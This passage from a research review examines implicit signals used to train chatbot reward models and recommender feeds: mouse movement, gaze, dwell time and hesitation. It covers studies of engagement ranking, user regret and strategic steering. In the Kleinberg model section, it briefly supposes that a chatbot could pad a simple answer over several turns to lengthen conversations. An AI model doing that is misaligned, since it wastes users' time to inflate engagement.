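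This makes it hard to tell whether the benefit came from the mouse data or from the training method. The researchers could separate the two by keeping the workers' choices and weighting each one by the mouse-based model's confidence. If that worked best, mouse traces would be most useful for measuring how strong a preference is, which is also what response times are meant to measure.

The AI judge adds uncertainty because its standards may differ from the workers'. Chang and colleagues checked it by paying people to rate Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 30 prompts, with two raters per answer. The raters saw an improvement after training with mouse and gaze features combined, but none after training with text. The researchers report that the AI judge's ratings agreed, although its average overall score rose by 0.47 points in both cases. The judge's ratings correlated with people's about as well as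 people's did with each other, but both correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.50.

This check did not include the mouse-only reward model, which had produced the largest gain, so no person has confirmed the 0.35 improvement. The choice of Llama 3.2 3B also matters because it is one of the two models for which the judge's full set of 300 scores favoured text over the mouse.

### What the mouse measured

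The mouse was informative largely because of the page layout. Each answer had its own box, and workers had to move the pointer into the box to scroll through a long answer. The pointer's position in the text closely followed the worker's gaze for medium and long answers, but the two were only weakly related for short answers, where the forest relied more on gaze. The gain from mouse-based training was also larger for long answers (0.43) than for short ones (0.22). The mouse features therefore probably measured largely how far and how long people scrolled.

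Most chatbots show one answer in a scrolling column, so the pointer cannot show which of two answers someone is reading, and phones have no pointer. Scrolling would still show how far someone had read.

Chang and colleagues also tested workers who saw one answer at a time, which is closer to normal use. The forest's predictions of their ratings from 1 to 5 explained only about 5% of the variation. The researchers point out that some workers give higher ratings than others and that few changed their rating much within a session. The forest did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 62.9% accuracy compared with 52.4% for text, but this test had only 248 comparisons.

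Another practical limit is that the reward model requires a mouse or gaze trace, so it cannot score an answer until someone has read it. An ordinary reward model can score answers that no user has seen. GazeReward can too, but only because it predicts gaze from the text instead of recording it from a user.

### Copies, edits and replies

Other researchers train on traces that are easier to interpret. Chang and colleagues cite work that uses people's edits to a model's text, their later replies in a conversation, and what they click or copy. An edit is especially informative because it shows what the user wanted changed.

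Wang and colleagues correct for answers that users like but don't copy, and this correction helps most when copying is rare. In one simulation, when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, the corrected method explained about 65 percentage points more of the variation in preferences than a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. When users copied 90%, the advantage fell to about 10 points.

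Wang and colleagues then used their reward model to train a language model to avoid harmful answers. The language model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, compared with 0.84 for the simpler approach. For the simulation, the researchers assumed that people copy only answers they like. They mention accidental clicks as an exception, but people also copy an answer to correct it or to show someone a mistake.

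Some developers already train deployed models on actions like these. Cursor, for example, trains on edits that stay in a user's code. Chang and colleagues say mouse movements are readily available in large quantities, but they do not report any company training a deployed chatbot on cursor movement or gaze.

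## What did recommender systems learn from optimizing dwell time?

Cursor movement and gaze are still experimental signals for chatbots, but video and social media platforms have ranked content by time spent for more than a decade. Time proved a better signal than clicks, because people who click on a disappointing item soon leave it. But ranking by time favours long items, and people don't always value what keeps them watching.

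### From clicks to time

People click before they have seen the item, and a click on a video still counts if the viewer leaves in annoyance after five seconds. A system that ranks by clicks therefore rewards clickbait, meaning headlines and preview images that promise more than the item delivers.

In 2012 YouTube changed its recommendations to favour videos that people kept watching over videos they only started. Cristos Goodrow, one of the company's engineering executives, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it believed the change gave viewers more value.

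Yahoo worked on a similar change for its home page, which mixed articles, videos and slideshows. Raw dwell times were hard to compare because people spend different amounts of time on different types of content and on different devices. In *Beyond Clicks* (2014), Yi, Hong and colleagues solved this by measuring how unusual each time was for its type:

z = (log t − μ) / σ

Here t is the dwell time, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log dwell time for that type of content on that device. Suppose people typically spend 60 seconds on an article and 30 on a slideshow, and one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling in both cases. A reader who spends 60 seconds on a slideshow is then one standard deviation above average, equivalent to spending 120 seconds on an article. The team used these adjusted times to weight clicks in training, and reported better rankings than with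 clicks alone.

### Predicting watch time

A platform has to choose which videos to show before the user watches them, so it needs to predict watch time. Covington, Adams and Sargin described YouTube's method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). Zou, Sun and colleagues call that method an industry standard in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024).

The method, weighted logistic regression, adapts a standard way of predicting clicks. It weights each click by the number of minutes watched and gives each showing without a click a weight of one. Suppose the system gives the same score s to N showings, and k of them lead to clicks with watch times T₁ to T_k. Training looks for the score that minimizes

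−(T₁ + … + T_k)·log p − (N − k)·log(1 − p), where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The minimum is at

e^s = p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + T_k) / (N − k)

When clicks are rare, N − k is almost the same as N, so e^s is close to the average watch time per showing. The system ranks videos by this number.

The table compares two hypothetical videos.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
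| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average minutes watched per click | 1 | 5 |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 200 |
| Learned value, e^s | 100/900 = 0.11 | 200/960 = 0.21 |
| True minutes per showing | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Video A ranks higher if the system sorts by clicks, and video B ranks higher if it sorts by expected watch time. In practice a neural network calculates the score from features of the user and the video, so it can also score videos that the user has never seen.

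The approximation becomes inaccurate when people play most of what they are shown. If nine showings in ten lead to a play, N − k is a tenth of N, and the learned value is ten times too high. The method therefore suits a page of thumbnails better than a feed in which videos play automatically.

TikTok has such a feed, and in December 2021 The New York Times reported how the app scored videos. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the formula as a weighted average of three predictions: whether the user will like the video, whether they will comment on it, and how long they will play it. Without the weights, we can't tell how much watch time matters relative to likes. Twitter's algorithm also took time into account. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User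 Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

### What a long stay can mean

Ranking by watch time favours long videos. Someone who finishes a 20-second video adds 20 seconds of watch time, while someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute adds 60 seconds. Ranking by the share of each video watched instead favours short videos, since the first person watched 100% and the second only 10%. Creators can exploit either measure by lengthening or shortening their videos.

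Zou and colleagues describe two corrections. One compares each watch time with those for videos of similar length, so one minute of a ten-minute video counts as a short watch if most viewers of those videos stayed longer. The other estimates how long the person would have watched if the video had not ended, since someone who finishes a 20-second video might have watched for another two minutes.

Factors other than length also complicate the use of dwell time. In 1994 Morita and Shinoda found that eight people spent longer reading the online discussion posts that they rated as more interesting. In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), Kelly and Belkin tested whether this held for ordinary computer use. They followed seven people for fourteen weeks, recording how long documents stayed on screen and asking how useful each one was. They found no general relationship between display time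 and usefulness. Display times depended on the person and the task, which makes sense because someone looking up a phone number needs a useful page for only a few seconds.

Seven people is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about training a chatbot on dwell time. People use chatbots for many different tasks, and a good answer often saves them time.

### When people stay longer than they want

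Even a perfect prediction of watch time would not show whether people are glad they watched. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

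Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and gets an average value v from each item while still interested. Each item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, an item makes the impulsive self move straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness".

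A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, after 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the user keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive self is hooked, which adds p/(1 − p) items that have no value and still use up time. In total,

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self never opens the app. The platform can see only the number of items.

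Suppose v = 3 and W = 1. The table shows what happens when a platform changes its content in different ways.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Much more moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 28 |

The last two changes both lengthen the average session from 5 items to 14. The platform sees the same average, but one change nearly triples the value of a session to the user and the other destroys most of it. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions grow to 15 items, and once p passes 0.91, the user deletes the app. Until then, the engagement data would show steady improvement.

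Less efficient content can also hold people longer. If v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, with p at zero, sessions double to 10 items and the value per session halves to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This involves no loss of self-control, and a chatbot could lengthen its conversations in the same way by spreading a simple answer over several turns.

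More moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always worse. Suppose that raising p from 0 towards 1 also raises v steadily from 3 towards 4, with q at 0.8. The user gets the most value at about 6 items per session. That value then falls to zero at about 20 items, where engagement is highest. Longer sessions are a good sign up to a point, but session length alone can't identify that point.

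In the model, the platform only wants to make its users happy. The harm comes from treating what people do as what they want, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to prevent it. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement works nearly perfectly if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

Two of the other assumptions matter for the sudden departure: that the reflective self correctly predicts how long it will scroll, and that there is only one kind of user. People who underestimate their own scrolling would keep opening an app that leaves them worse off. If some users were more impulsive than others, users would leave at different times, and a platform that counted visitors as well as session lengths would get some warning.

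The model also assumes a fixed supply of content, but real recommenders keep learning. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that break reminders could cut unwanted scrolling, since a reminder is an item with very low moreishness. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a similar campaign, in which a short-video platform promoted sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo and colleagues explain that the campaign exposed people to content they turned out to want, and the recommender then showed them more of it. A recommender trained on engagement can therefore learn even from how people react to an attempt to reduce engagement.

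### Feeds that learn from automatic behaviour

The theory predicts that systems trained on less deliberate behaviour will serve people's considered preferences less well. Agan and colleagues tested this by studying favouritism towards one's own group, which many people would reject on reflection.

In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers attached random names to the recommendations to suggest the race and gender of the person making each one. Some participants had five minutes and a fast clock that counted milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. Participants with more time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group, while rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The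 algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about 1 place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

Because the researchers assigned the time pressure, the objection that fast choices may be easy ones doesn't apply to these results. A second experiment with 753 white men gave weaker support. Participants favoured their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when not, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices again showed the larger bias, 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices. Since the rushed participants were no more biased than the others, time pressure can't easily explain this difference between the algorithms.

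The team then examined two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed ranks posts, which people mostly scroll past without much thought, while People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported putting more thought into adding friends than into interacting with posts.

For the News Feed, 662 people in the United States shared their screens with an interviewer and looked at the first 60 items, rating each post by a person from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such gap in friend suggestions among 436 of the users, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. They repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts by friends of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher. The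 researchers again detected no gap in friend suggestions, but with this smaller sample they could not rule out one of up to 0.84 places.

The contrast fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in other ways besides how much thought people give to their choices. The researchers also measured preference differently, asking how much people wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. Because Facebook's formula is private, nobody outside the company can tell whether dwell time, likes or something else produced the bias.

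A smaller comparison suggests that people's likes and comments were skewed even more toward their own group than the feed was. Users' own group produced 45% of the posts they rated highest, 51% of the first ten posts in their feed, and 60% of the last ten posts they had liked or commented on. The 60% figure comes from only 104 people, who were reacting to posts the feed had already selected.

### Engagement ranking on Twitter

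Milli and colleagues compared what an engagement-based feed selects with what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 Twitter users' algorithmic feeds and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated their tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but users in this study said they wanted to see its tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

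This is evidence about engagement ranking in general rather than dwell time alone, because Twitter combined its prediction of lingering with nine other predictions. The study also covers only one point in time and about twenty tweets per person.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect standard. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the new feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Agan and colleagues, however, had found that people's stated preferences were less biased than the feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may deliberately favour their own political side in a way they don't favour their own race or religion.

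### Feed experiments from 2026

Three large experiments have since changed what people saw on a platform and measured the effects. None tested dwell time on its own, but together they show that the time people spend on a platform is only loosely related to what they get from it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives that promoted constructive posts or reliable news. If the platforms had already maximized time spent, every alternative should have reduced it. Average time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

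Hostility between Democrats and Republicans fell slightly, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations. The worse experiences came mainly from the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. Content that is good for public debate isn't necessarily pleasant, so a platform that adopts a goal other than time spent still has to decide whose benefit to measure.

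In a study published in *Nature*, William Brady and colleagues built feeds on the social network Bluesky and assigned 2,000 Americans to them for eight weeks. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, an engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed, which limited the influence of the most extreme and prolific users, reduced toxic content. After the election, its users enjoyed the platform more than users of the engagement-based feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the effects may differ on other platforms.

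Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people in the United States took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Milli and colleagues suggest that such effects may last because people come to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them. If so, a chronological feed also reflects the algorithm's earlier recommendations and is an imperfect baseline for what people would choose on their own.

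### Watching without wanting

Zou and colleagues tried to identify the time that people regret spending and remove it from the training signal. They use "hesitation" to mean uncertainty about whether an item is interesting, rather than a measured delay. They use "tolerance" for cases where the person keeps watching or browsing and then decides that the item wasn't worth it.

Two surveys run through a Chinese website for software developers received 6,644 and 3,864 responses, of which 5,556 and 2,879 were valid. Ninety-four percent of respondents had felt unsure about a recommendation. Fifty-nine percent felt frustrated after spending a lot of time on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The experience is clearly familiar, but the 70% were predicting what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and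 people often don't follow through on such predictions.

The evidence from usage records was mixed. On the shopping site Taobao, people who often clicked on products without buying or saving them were more likely to click less the following week. That would probably happen anyway, because people who click unusually often one week tend to return to normal the next. The evidence from the short-video app Kuaishou avoids this problem. People who watched smaller shares of their videos were more likely to watch fewer videos the following week.

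The live test took place on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model had treated every click as a success. The researchers counted a click as a success only if the person watched a larger share of the video than their average. In one version, the other clicks counted as failures, like videos the person had ignored. In a second version, they counted as weak successes, with a weight between 0 and 1 that shrank the further the viewing fell below the person's average.

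Each method had two week-long tests, with 80,000 users in each test group. The table shows the average changes compared with the existing system.

| Treatment of short viewings | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failures, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak successes, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak successes, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

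People were slightly more likely to return the next day, even though they spent less time on the platform in three of the four tests. Zou and colleagues conclude that the new labels removed wasted time.

Retention probably improved, but the evidence is uncertain. Daily results ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, and the paper reports no significance test. If we treat the 28 daily results as independent, they average 0.49% with a standard error of about 0.19. That would make an overall gain likely, although no single week is convincing.

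It is less clear that the new labels identified unwanted viewing. Most people watch a large share of videos for less than their own average time, including some they like. Short videos are also easier to finish, so the new labels may have led the system to recommend shorter videos, which would reduce time on the platform without making anyone's time better spent. The test also compared the new labels, which were based on watch time, with an old system that counted clicks, so it is better evidence that watch time beats clicks than that watch time is misleading.

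Retention is also a form of engagement. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may return out of habit or because they have no alternative, and the live test did not measure whether users were more satisfied.

### The platforms' corrections

Platforms have good reasons to rank by engagement, since the data is plentiful and the ranking helps keep users. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues reviewed public evidence after a workshop with industry experts. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement retains users, but also that adding quality measures and survey answers can retain more of them. A platform may therefore have a commercial reason to look beyond watch time.

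YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Goodrow writes that the company counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime" and trains a model on these ratings to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched. The method uses a small amount of explicit feedback to correct a very large number of implicit signals.

The developers of a research platform for news recommendation value surveys because they can reveal how satisfied passive users are. But few people answer them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) reports very low engagement with its weekly surveys, even though the team tried to keep them short. As with thumbs-up buttons, the people who do answer may also be unrepresentative.

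In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, a platform can still learn a lot from a small survey asking people how much they had wanted to watch. In the example with p = 0.8, they would say about 5 items, but they actually watched 9. The 4 extra items equal p/(1 − p), so the platform could calculate how moreish its content is. But it shouldn't simply minimize the extra items, because people who never open the app have no regrets but also get no value from it.

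Agan and colleagues propose using surveys to correct the ranking. The platform would ask a sample of users how much they want to see particular posts, then train a model to predict the gap between their answers and their engagement. Suppose that, on a common scale, posts about celebrity feuds score 0.30 for engagement but 0.18 in surveys, while cooking posts score 0.20 and 0.22. The model would learn to subtract 0.12 from the celebrity posts' engagement score and add 0.02 to the cooking posts' score, which would rank cooking higher. The survey needs only enough examples of each kind of post, because the platform can apply the correction to similar posts and users.

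Without a survey, a platform could compare signals that require different amounts of thought. If people linger over a type of post but rarely comment on it or share it, dwell time may be a poor guide to what they want. But more deliberate signals aren't always better. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research in which X's algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with users' own stated values. The algorithm gave replies much more weight than likes, and people often reply to posts that anger them. Writing a reply takes thought, but the person may not want more posts like the one they are answering. Some users also click or like strategically because they expect the algorithm to use this data.

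### Inferring what people want

All these corrections are attempts to infer what people wanted from what they did. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that this should be the explicit aim of any algorithm trained on human behaviour. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect prediction of how long someone will scroll doesn't show whether they want to.

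They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's sonar records how long sound takes to return, and finding an object's position from that time requires the physics of sound in water. Inferring a state of mind from behaviour likewise requires a theory of how the state of mind produced the behaviour. Adding goals to a recommender, such as variety as well as watch time, does not meet this requirement if none of the goals measures what people want.

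The drift-diffusion model is the kind of theory Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind, since it lets a researcher infer a difference in value from a choice and its timing. They write that psychology rarely offers this much precision. For example, it may predict that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, but not how much more, which an engineer needs to know to correct for the effect.

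An imperfect correction can still be useful. People click on the top web search results partly because they see them first, so a search engine that treats every click as approval will keep favouring the results it already ranks highly. Researchers used eye tracking to measure how people read a page of results, and search engines could then allow for the effect of position when they learned from clicks. This improved the rankings, even though most of the searcher's state of mind remained unknown.

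## How much control do people have over these signals?

Corrections based on past behaviour rely on people behaving the same way when they know that a system is learning from them. Some people change their behaviour instead, for example by skipping a song they enjoy because they don't want to hear ten more like it. Experiments show that people have some control even over their gaze and timing.

### Gaze and pupil size

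A sudden change on a screen draws the eye even when people are trying to look elsewhere. In *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018) asked ten volunteers and two of the researchers to look straight at the one orange circle in a ring of red ones. On half of the trials, an extra red circle appeared at the moment they had to move their eyes. Their eyes went to the extra circle on about half of those trials. These mistaken movements began after 0.16 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for movements that went straight to the target. The two researchers, who knew what the experiment was about, made these mistakes about as often as the volunteers. The median participant noticed only 40% of their own errors.

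Preparation helps people control their gaze. According to *Our Eyes do Not Always Go Where we Want Them to Go*, a new object doesn't disrupt the eye movement if people have had enough time to focus on the target's location beforehand. Mahon and colleagues also cite work in which an explicit warning reduced errors.

Objects associated with a reward attract the eye too. Pearson and Le Pelley (2020), in *Learning to avoid looking*, paid 98 students for looking quickly at a diamond. The colour of a circle elsewhere on the screen showed whether the trial was worth ten cents or one. For half of the students, looking at the circle cancelled the payment, yet they looked at it on 12.9% of ten-cent trials and 10.0% of one-cent trials. The other half, whose payment wasn't affected by looking at the circle, did so on 16.4% and 10.0% of trials. The penalty therefore more than halved the extra looks that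 the ten-cent colour attracted, but didn't eliminate them. On ten-cent trials alone, the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the second half of the task.

Those students had to discover the penalty for themselves. Mahlberg, Pearson and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Distractor Information Reduces Reward-Related Attentional Capture*, explained the penalty to 35 students in advance, and they still looked more often at the colour that signalled a large reward. Telling them before a trial which colour to expect removed this difference, but it didn't reduce the total number of glances, because they looked at the low-reward colour more often.

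*Don't let it distract you* describes an experiment in which the rewarding colour attracted the eye even though it did not stand out from the others. This happened mostly in the fastest eye movements. The effect can also continue after the reward ends. Camara, Manohar and Husain (2013), in *Past rewards capture spatial attention and action choices*, found that people's gaze was drawn more strongly to objects in places where they had earlier earned rewards, even when looking there now led to a punishment.

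Even so, the students in the penalty experiment kept their eyes off the circle on more than four trials in five. Control seems weakest in the first fraction of a second, but someone comparing two chatbot answers has far longer than that and could deliberately spend ten seconds looking at the one they like less. A developer could keep only the earliest glances, which are the hardest to fake, but these may have little to do with preference. In the first experiment, the extra red circle drew early glances even though nobody wanted it. When people chose between AI-generated images, their first fixation did not predict the choice, while their last one, which they had plenty of time to control, predicted it best.

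People have less direct control over their pupils. The autonomic nervous system sets their size, and most people can't widen them on command. They can do it indirectly, by looking at something darker or doing difficult mental arithmetic. Because mental effort widens the pupils, a developer could mistake it for interest.

### Hiding a delay

Bargaining gives people a financial reason to hide their hesitation. A buyer who hesitates before rejecting a price probably came close to accepting it, so the seller needs to lower it only a little. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) tested whether buyers hide their hesitation in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*. A computer gave each buyer a private value for an item, between 0 and 100 units, and the seller named a price. If the buyer rejected it, the seller could make one more offer, but any gains from a deal were then a fifth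 smaller.

Ninety students played under two conditions, in different orders. In one, the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer had decided. In the other, the computer withheld every decision until 11 seconds had passed.

Buyers answered faster when sellers could see their timing, but only in the second half of the experiment. Even then, they took longer to reject better offers, so their timing still revealed how much they valued the item. Sellers exploited this by asking more from slow buyers. After a rejection, sellers earned 13.7 units on average when timing was visible and 10.7 when it was hidden. Buyers earned less when it was visible (18.4 versus 21.1), although that difference could be due to chance.

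In the first half, neither side seemed to use timing, probably because they didn't notice it. In a second experiment, 66 people saw the buyers' response times in writing, and they charged slow buyers more without any hint that they should. When they took the buyer's role and chose between two past negotiations, they favoured the one with faster rejections.

The drift-diffusion model explains why the disguise was incomplete. A buyer can speed up a close decision by lowering the boundary, which means settling for less evidence, but can't make the decision easier. With a drift of 1, halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 units and the chance of choosing the better option from 88% to 73%. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that slowing down doesn't reduce accuracy, because anyone can decide and then wait. They also cite data from millions of eBay negotiations,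 in which even experienced sellers' response times reflected the quality of the offers they received.

People can therefore fake a long response time easily, but to fake a short one they have to risk a poor choice, which someone who cares about the answer will want to avoid. Paid annotators may not care about the answer. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison can finish sooner by choosing at random, and a reward model that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would learn from those careless answers as if they were firm preferences.

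### What listeners do when they know the algorithm is learning

Dwell time should be easier to control than gaze or hesitation. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people use that control to influence their recommendations (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657 of them, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

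Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player picked songs at random regardless of what people did, so differences between groups came from what they believed about the algorithm. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to the time they spent on each song. A third group received no such information.

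People told about likes and dislikes used them on an average of 11.7 songs per session, compared with 6.4 for people told about dwell time. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages put it closer to 1.8. Part of the gap arose because the dwell-time group liked or disliked 3.0 fewer songs than the group given no information. The dwell-time group apparently concluded that the like and dislike buttons no longer mattered much. They weren't simply doing what the researchers seemed to ask, because their instructions hadn't mentioned the buttons.

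The effects on dwell time were less clear. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the instruction had no effect. The researchers corrected these values for the number of comparisons and counted a result as significant if p was below 0.05.

| What people believed | Average dwell time | Spread of dwell times |
|---|---|---|
| They would get personal recommendations | Shorter, significant (p = 0.006) | Smaller, significant (p < 0.001) |
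| The algorithm mainly used dwell time | No significant change | Larger, only suggestive (p = 0.06) |
| The algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes | No significant change | Smaller, only suggestive (p = 0.06) |

The paper's discussion calls the last of these changes in spread significant, but that is true only before the correction.

Someone using dwell time to communicate would stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, so their dwell times would vary more. The suggestive result for people told about dwell time fits this, but the firmer results don't. People who expected recommendations moved through the songs more quickly and evenly, and liked or disliked 3.6 more of them. They seem to have tried to rate as many songs as possible. The experiment shows that dwell time depends on what people think a system will do for them, but it is weak evidence that they use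 it to steer the system. A developer who took the shorter times as a sign of dislike would have been wrong, because both groups heard the same random mix.

Some of this adaptation may have been unconscious. Even participants who said they had not changed their behaviour between sessions used the buttons more after hearing about likes and less after hearing about dwell time.

Cen and colleagues also asked whether people try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in daily life. About 47% clearly described doing so. That figure is rough, because the question gave examples of such behaviour and ChatGPT's classifications of the answers varied widely over ten attempts. One person leaves uninteresting items quickly in case the algorithm counts lingering as interest. During the experiment, another gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands.

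### The cost of steering

Steering an algorithm can mean giving up something enjoyable. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a person must look for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. As in the earlier model of two selves, a reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximizes the time people stay, but infers each user's type only from whether they engage.

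One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose everyone listens to the singer's songs for longer and most other users prefer them, so the algorithm plays them by default. The listener values each of these recommendations at 3 and each calm one at 4. By accepting everything, the listener gets 3 every time. Refusing the singer once yields nothing for that recommendation, but it reveals what kind of user this is, so every later recommendation is worth 4.

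If r(a) is the value of the tempting item and r(b) the value of the better one, refusing pays off over n recommendations when (n − 1)·r(b) is greater than n·r(a), which means

n > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The threshold here is 4/(4 − 3) = 4. Shirali derives the same threshold for people who value each future step a little less than the one before. If each step is worth γ times the previous one, with γ below 1, their effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which replaces n. A listener with a horizon shorter than four steps keeps accepting the singer, and the algorithm keeps playing the same songs. The threshold rises as the tempting item becomes more enjoyable, and would be 20 if the singer's songs were worth 3.8.

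A button for expressing disinterest makes it easier to steer the algorithm, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose the singer's songs hold the listener for ten minutes and calm music for five, and pressing the button lowers the listener's payoff by 0.5. The listener can press it and still accept the singer just under half the time. At that rate the singer's songs hold the listener for less than five minutes on average, so the algorithm does better by playing calm music. The first recommendation is then worth about 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 instead of 0, and the threshold falls from 4 to 3.

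| Recommendations | Value of accepting everything | Value of refusing once | Value with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 | 37 |

Users can also steer the algorithm without giving anything up. If enough of them would refuse the singer, the algorithm plays calm music from the start, and those who want calm music don't have to refuse anything.

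In other respects, the model makes steering look easier than it probably is. Shirali assumes that the algorithm starts with accurate information about how each kind of user behaves, so a single refusal is enough to steer it. If steering took five refusals, the listener would have to look more than 20 recommendations ahead. The model also assumes that the reflective self makes the one decision that the algorithm learns from. If the algorithm learned from a glance at the singer's photograph instead, the listener could refuse every song and still appear to want them.

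### Honesty and the power to object

A signal that people control can mislead a developer. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and gets more likes. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may be pressing the button more often to correct bad ones. People can also misreport their tastes without meaning to, for instance by asking for documentaries when they would enjoy a comedy more. Signals that people control less are harder to distort in these ways, and people don't have to work to steer their recommendations.

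Signals that people control let them disagree with their own reactions, which is the main argument for using them. A person who slows down to look at a picture of a car crash can press a dislike button to avoid seeing more. If the system learns only from the slowing down, the person has to stop looking, and in the gaze experiments people did not fully manage that even when looking cost them money. Some apparent gaming is also an attempt to help. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated was still correctly indicating that they liked the genre.

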